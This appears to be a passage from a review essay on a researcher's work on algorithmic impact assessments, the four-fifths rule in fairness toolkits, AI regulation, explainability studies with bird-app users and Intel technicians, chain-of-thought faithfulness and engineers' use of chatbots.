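A plaintiff must also have standing to bring a case in federal court, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that fear of future harm is not enough, and in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that a "bare procedural violation" is not enough either. A job applicant may not even know that software rejected her.

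A law requiring AIAs would help with the first obstacle by producing documents. European data protection law has already had a similar effect in the Netherlands, where ride-hail workers won a case that required Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose data about them. An AIA law would help less with standing. Metcalf and colleagues hope that a legal right to a proper assessment would let people sue, but after *Spokeo* a plaintiff would still need a concrete injury. That requirement might exclude a group worried about future applicants, though an applicant whom the software had rejected might meet it.

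Under NEPA, opponents of a project can challenge an agency's decision to approve it. If a company only had to file its AIA with a regulator, there might be no decision to challenge. The papers' proposal therefore needs a regulator that formally accepts or rejects assessments, which is a much more demanding system than a duty to report.

### The four-fifths rule

The courts paper makes discrimination sound harder to prove than it sometimes is. It suggests that people must prove that an algorithm's unequal treatment was intentional, but American employment law also recognises disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it. A year earlier, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) had noted that intent is irrelevant to such a finding. It examined how computer scientists had reduced this body of law to one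 number. Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen worked at Parity, the New York company that issued the paper.

The four-fifths threshold comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for tests and other selection procedures. Suppose an employer selects 60 per cent of the applicants in one group and 45 per cent in another. The ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths (0.8), so the agencies would "generally" regard it as evidence of adverse impact.

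The guidelines list exceptions. If each group had 20 applicants and the employer selected 12 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio would be 0.75, which fails, but chance could easily produce a gap of three people. If each group had 2,000 applicants and the rates were 60 and 50 per cent, the ratio would be 0.83, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a gap of 200 people. The guidelines allow agencies to disregard the first result and pursue the second.

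In court, the plaintiff has to choose a suitable population for comparison, and this choice can decide the case. For firefighters serving Brooklyn, it might be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. She then needs an appropriate statistical test and evidence that the employer's practice caused the gap. The employer can still win by showing that the practice serves a business necessity, though a less discriminatory alternative may defeat that defence. Watkins and colleagues conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb for agencies with too few staff to investigate everyone.

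In 2015 computer scientists turned the rule into a formula called "disparate impact", but they changed the comparison. The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, while the formula divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If the minority in the example were the group selected at 60 per cent, the formula would give 60 divided by 45, or 1.33, which would not be flagged, while the ratio under the guidelines would still be 0.75.

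The result also depends on whether the programmer counts selections or rejections. If two groups have selection rates of 98 and 90 per cent, the ratio of those rates is a comfortable 0.92, but the second group is rejected five times as often as the first.

Software toolkits for checking fairness spread the threshold. Aequitas gave a "pass" to ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, even for measures that the guidelines don't mention. The documentation for another, Audit-AI, called 0.8 a legal requirement. Watkins and colleagues count more than 600,000 downloads of such toolkits, but this overstates the problem. About 392,000 were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which they praise for avoiding both the threshold and the legal name. The other three open-source toolkits had about 284,000, and a download doesn't show that anyone relied on the ratio as legal advice. The error they identify is still real. It also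 clearly shows how an impact can stop reflecting a harm, since an employer can adjust its data until the ratio passes without finding out whether it is excluding people unfairly.

### Duties to assess in 2026

The European Union imposes the most extensive duties on paper. Its data protection law already requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. In 2021, Data & Society observed that the first draft relied largely on developers to vouch for their own compliance. The final Act also requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, and to notify a supervisory authority of the results.

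That duty does not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI inside products that other safety laws regulate.

The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have made large companies assess their systems, but Congress did not pass it. New York City passed a narrower law on hiring software, Local Law 144. Employers that use it must publish an independent audit for racial and gender bias and notify applicants. Metcalf and colleagues welcomed the law because it gave jobseekers information and a route to court. They contrasted it with Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over discriminatory housing advertisements, which imposed a fine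 and court supervision but gave users no new rights.

Metcalf then helped test the New York law with researchers from Cornell University and Data & Society. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if software plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Canada's defence department had reasoned similarly about its hiring tool. A jobseeker who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

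## Explaining AI to the people who use it, at Princeton and Intel

Regulators and courts are the main readers of an impact assessment, but at Princeton Watkins also studied what people want to know about an AI system while they are using it. This work concerned explainability, the degree to which people can learn, in a form they can use, why a system gave a particular output. Developers had built most explanation methods to inspect their own models, and researchers had seldom asked ordinary users about those methods.

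### What bird-watchers wanted from an explanation

Watkins worked on two papers with Sunnie Kim, the lead author, and Olga Russakovsky, Ruth Fong and Andrés Monroy-Hernández, all of Princeton. In July and August 2022 they interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose users who ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to people who worked with them, and from people who had no idea that Merlin used AI to people who developed AI systems.

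In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) gave their 20 participants a list of questions about the app's data, accuracy and reasoning, and most wanted to know the answers. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, many said they would not go out of their way. One preferred not to know, saying "I don't want to ruin the mystique." A questionnaire alone would have overstated the demand for technical detail. All 20, however, wanted information that would help them use the app. Several asked about its confidence in an answer, and one wanted to see which seconds of a recording it had matched to which bird.

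The researchers then showed each participant three real identifications by Merlin, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation for each. They had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the explanations themselves and told the participants they had done this.

| Explanation | What the user sees | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Colour over the parts of the photo that mattered to the model | Mixed; many complained that it just highlighted the bird |
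| Examples | Training photos that the model treats as similar | Easy to grasp, but no sign of which features mattered |
| Concepts | Named features, such as a long beak, with numbers for and against | Close to how birders reason, though the numbers put some people off |
| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each paired with a similar part of a training photo | The favourite of 14 participants; some found it cluttered |

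Seven participants said that explanations would help them decide when to believe the app, which is the use researchers usually have in mind. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds without it. Four wanted to learn how to give the app better photographs, which is what the paper's title refers to. One of these four already avoided blurry pictures and raised the contrast of dull ones before uploading. Three participants with a strong background in AI wanted to use the explanations to send corrections to the developers.

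The drivers in Watkins's doctoral research also worked to give software a better picture, but they had to do it to earn a living, while a bird-watcher can ignore a bad answer. Being told that the light was too poor would therefore be much more useful to a driver whose selfie has failed, although a platform might worry about giving the same advice to impostors.

The explanations were mock-ups, so the study shows what people thought they would like but cannot show whether real explanations would teach them anything. One participant warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm a learner. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people tended to believe an AI system's output more readily when it came with an explanation. This is a particular risk with the kinds of explanation participants liked best, which they liked for resembling a birder's reasoning. The resemblance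 would be just as persuasive if the model had reached its answer in some other way.

### Trusting an app and accepting its answer

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, used the same interviews to study trust. They took their definition from research on organisations, where trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas accepting a particular answer is an action. An experiment that counts how often people follow an AI system's advice therefore measures reliance, and people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust.

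Most participants thought Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten, and many trusted it because they respected the Cornell lab. They still checked its answers, and were suspicious if the species was rare in the area or was one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. Some compared their photo with reference pictures, looked for a bird the app had identified only by sound, or asked other birders. Several ignored any answer they couldn't confirm.

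Beginners could do much less of this. One said of the app, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but added that they knew too little to notice mistakes. The people who most need an expert system may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest building experts' checking methods into the app so that beginners can use them too.

The researchers also asked whether participants would recommend Merlin to a vet who had to treat a sick bird and could not identify it. Some saw no harm in trying. Others reasoned that if a vet could not identify the bird, the app probably couldn't either, and one suspected that Merlin's developers had not trained it on sick birds. A person can thus trust an app in general and still have good reasons not to use it for a particular task. However, the scenario was hypothetical, and the sample included only active users, so it left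 out anyone who had given up on Merlin after a run of bad identifications.

Trust based on a developer's reputation is reliable only if the reputation is deserved, and companies try to shape their reputations. Watkins co-wrote *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI start-ups. Pressure from outside their companies led the entrepreneurs to adopt hyped marketing messages about AI that diverged from their own scientific values.

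### MARIE and the technicians who train it

At Intel Labs, Watkins joined Lama Nachman's group and worked on MARIE, an assistant for technicians in chip manufacturing. MARIE watches technicians through cameras, learns from the spoken labels they give their actions, and guides people through the task. The idea builds on simpler assistants. *Human-in-the-Loop Approaches For Task Guidance In Manufacturing Settings* describes one, a dialogue system that parses the written specifications of a manufacturing process, captures what the technician does, and helps with the relevant steps.

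Some of the technicians teaching MARIE their job feared that they were training their replacements. Watkins addressed this fear in a June 2023 podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, saying she thought machines were many years from being able to do such manual troubleshooting.

Her answer deals with only one way of losing a job. A system that can talk a novice through a repair might also make it easier to replace an experienced technician with a lower-paid worker. Watkins was describing her own employer's project. Her account is good evidence of what the team intended, but it cannot show how Intel's managers will use the system or whether the technicians found her answer reassuring.

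*Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) gives her prediction slight support. It describes an assistant that guides people through assembling furniture or cooking while they still do all the manual work. But its designers set out to build an adviser, so it provides little evidence of what robots can do. Three years is also too short to refute a forecast of "many years".

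*What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's work with technicians. It draws on interviews with people building collaborative AI systems at an industry research lab, and on observations from two years of developing the manufacturing assistant. The engineers wanted interaction with AI to be "natural", mostly meaning that people could keep working without interruption. Watkins and colleagues point out that natural conversation is full of interruptions because people use them to clear up misunderstandings.

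They propose that designers borrow five features of human interaction. People often work out the goal of a conversation as they talk (indeterminacy). Each setting has its own norms (contextual integrity), and people have ways to signal that the setting is changing (contextual controls), as when a speaker ends a presentation by asking for questions. Trust involves vulnerability and some healthy mistrust. People also rephrase things until others understand them (translation).

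One incident shows why the signals matter. The team asked a technician to hold a bearing up to the camera. He had already demonstrated his task many times, and asked, "don't you guys already know what this looks like?" The developers had moved on from recording tasks to training a new model on objects, but nobody had told him. They then added an explanation of the change to such requests. In another case, technicians trying to clear the camera's view kept moving objects the wrong way, so the team marked out the view with tape on the workbench.

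The developers had explained to one technician that expressions such as "right now" helped the system match his speech to the video. Like the bird-watchers, he wanted an explanation he could act on. He went further than the developers expected and asked for a list of phrases he could say on purpose to help the system learn.

Watkins and colleagues report that their changes reduced confusion and produced much more usable data, but they give no figures and leave proper testing to later work. The incidents are convincing evidence of how misunderstandings arise, but much weaker evidence that the five features would improve other systems, particularly since the same team made the changes and judged the results.

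In *ACE, Action and Control via Explanations*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025) drew on the same idea to propose that language models should give users of such assistants explanations that let them act on and control the system. They did not test the proposal experimentally.

A guidance system also has to answer questions. For *QA-TOOLBOX* (2024), Ramesh Manuvinakurike, Watkins and eight colleagues used language models to expand representative exchanges with technicians into more than 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, then tested existing models on them. A collection that large can show where a model fails on this kind of question, but because models generated most of it, it is not a record of 200,000 things technicians wanted to know.

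### Written reasoning as an explanation

Some language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Some researchers have proposed using this reasoning as a ready-made explanation. In 2025 Watkins and her Intel colleagues tested the idea on the MARIE project, using toy vehicles in place of factory machines.

The team compiled 43 questions about taking apart and rebuilding each of three toys and worked with technicians to compile another 152 about the workplace and the assistant itself. They used several copies of a language model to answer the questions. One planned the steps, others found relevant documents or wrote the answer, and another checked it for safety. The team tested this setup with three fairly small models and with three counterparts trained to reason in writing. Human reviewers and another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers from −1 for a dangerous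 one to 1 for a correct one.

The reasoning models scored significantly lower. The quality of the reasoning was only weakly related to the quality of the answer, and much of the reasoning was incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong.

When someone asked what a toy truck's "dump box" was connected to, the model began with the toy but drifted to real machinery, describing a clutch and a transmission that the toy did not have. In another case, it reasoned that it could communicate only in English because its instructions mentioned no other language, although it could reply in others. A technician would have had to read a long passage to reach a wrong answer, and would have needed to already know the right answer to see where the reasoning failed.

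The accuracy result may not hold for larger models, because all six models tested had between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test also covered only one system. The scoring was also not very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-4o and the human reviewers agreed at 0.48 on the workplace questions and 0.28 on the toys.

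Even bad reasoning can be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. A weak correlation between two sets of quality scores therefore cannot show whether the reasoning was faithful. The passage about the clutch may well show what went wrong, and the team used it to form hypotheses about the fault, so it was of some help to a developer, though it was almost no help to a technician.

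Other researchers have taken up that question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of the model. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, disputes a common test of whether this reasoning is faithful, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. The reply argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it omits the hint.

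Watkins has also helped to organise workshops on human-centred explainable AI, the field this work belongs to. She is one of many people listed as authors on a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, but the list does not show how much each person contributed.

### Generative AI in chip design

Intel's engineers were using generative AI too. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten hardware and seven software engineers at a large chip company. The paper does not name the company, but its five authors all worked at Intel, and one of its categories for sorting the interviews is "Intel-specific language". The engineers used in-house chatbots that had been available for about six months.

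None of the seven engineers who gave opinions about accuracy regarded errors as a reason to avoid the tools, although the researchers had expected accuracy to be the engineers' main concern. Engineers already assume that people make mistakes, so they review one another's code and test each part of a program, and checking takes up more than half the work of developing a chip. They expected these procedures to catch a chatbot's errors as well.

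The work of getting a usable answer bothered them more. Eleven had trouble with how the chatbots read documents, for example when a chatbot took a figure from the cell next to the right one in a table. Nine found answers too generic. Six reported failures with numbers, such as miscounting the bits in a string, and "Intel-specific language" also came up six times. Moss and colleagues attribute most of these problems to general-purpose chatbots lacking context that an engineer has, such as the team's conventions, the version of the programming language and who will read the email.

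The engineers dealt with it by breaking up tasks, refining their requests and spelling out the background. One gave the chatbot 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, because with 100 lines "it can start going off the rails a little bit." Coding tools can now handle far more code, but even a much better model can't follow a team's unwritten habits unless somebody describes them. Moss and colleagues recommend letting small teams choose which documents a chatbot draws on, marking the uncertain parts of its answers, and showing users the hidden instructions that developers attach to every request. An engineer drafting a technical email could then see, for instance, that developers had told the chatbot to write for schoolchildren.

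The conclusion that accuracy was secondary depends partly on how the researchers sorted the complaints. A chatbot that reads the wrong cell or miscounts bits has given an inaccurate answer, but they counted such errors as other forms of "trouble". Inaccuracy was also the judgement they recorded most often about the tools. The interviews better support a narrower conclusion, that experienced engineers can tolerate errors they expect to catch. Eight of the 17 doubted that a novice would spot inaccurate output. Beginners in the Merlin study similarly could not tell when the app had named the wrong bird.

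The sample also favoured satisfied users. Engineers counted as intensive users only if they had generated more than 500,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, with the company's tools in the previous 30 days. An engineer who had stopped using the chatbots because of their mistakes would not have met that threshold.

Intel researchers interviewed Intel engineers about Intel's own software, and an internal risk and compliance team reviewed the interviews and approved the privacy measures. Working inside the company gave the researchers access that outsiders would struggle to get, and the engineers' complaints suggest they felt able to speak fairly freely. But employees may still have held back criticism of their managers or of pressure to use the tools, and outsiders cannot examine the chatbots, whose technical details Intel withheld.

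The same limit applies to Intel's Responsible AI Advisory Council and its ethical impact assessment. Employees can describe the questions used to review a project, but that does not show how often Intel changes or stops a project as a result. Both are also internal, so on their own they do not make Intel accountable in the sense Watkins and her colleagues used at Data & Society.
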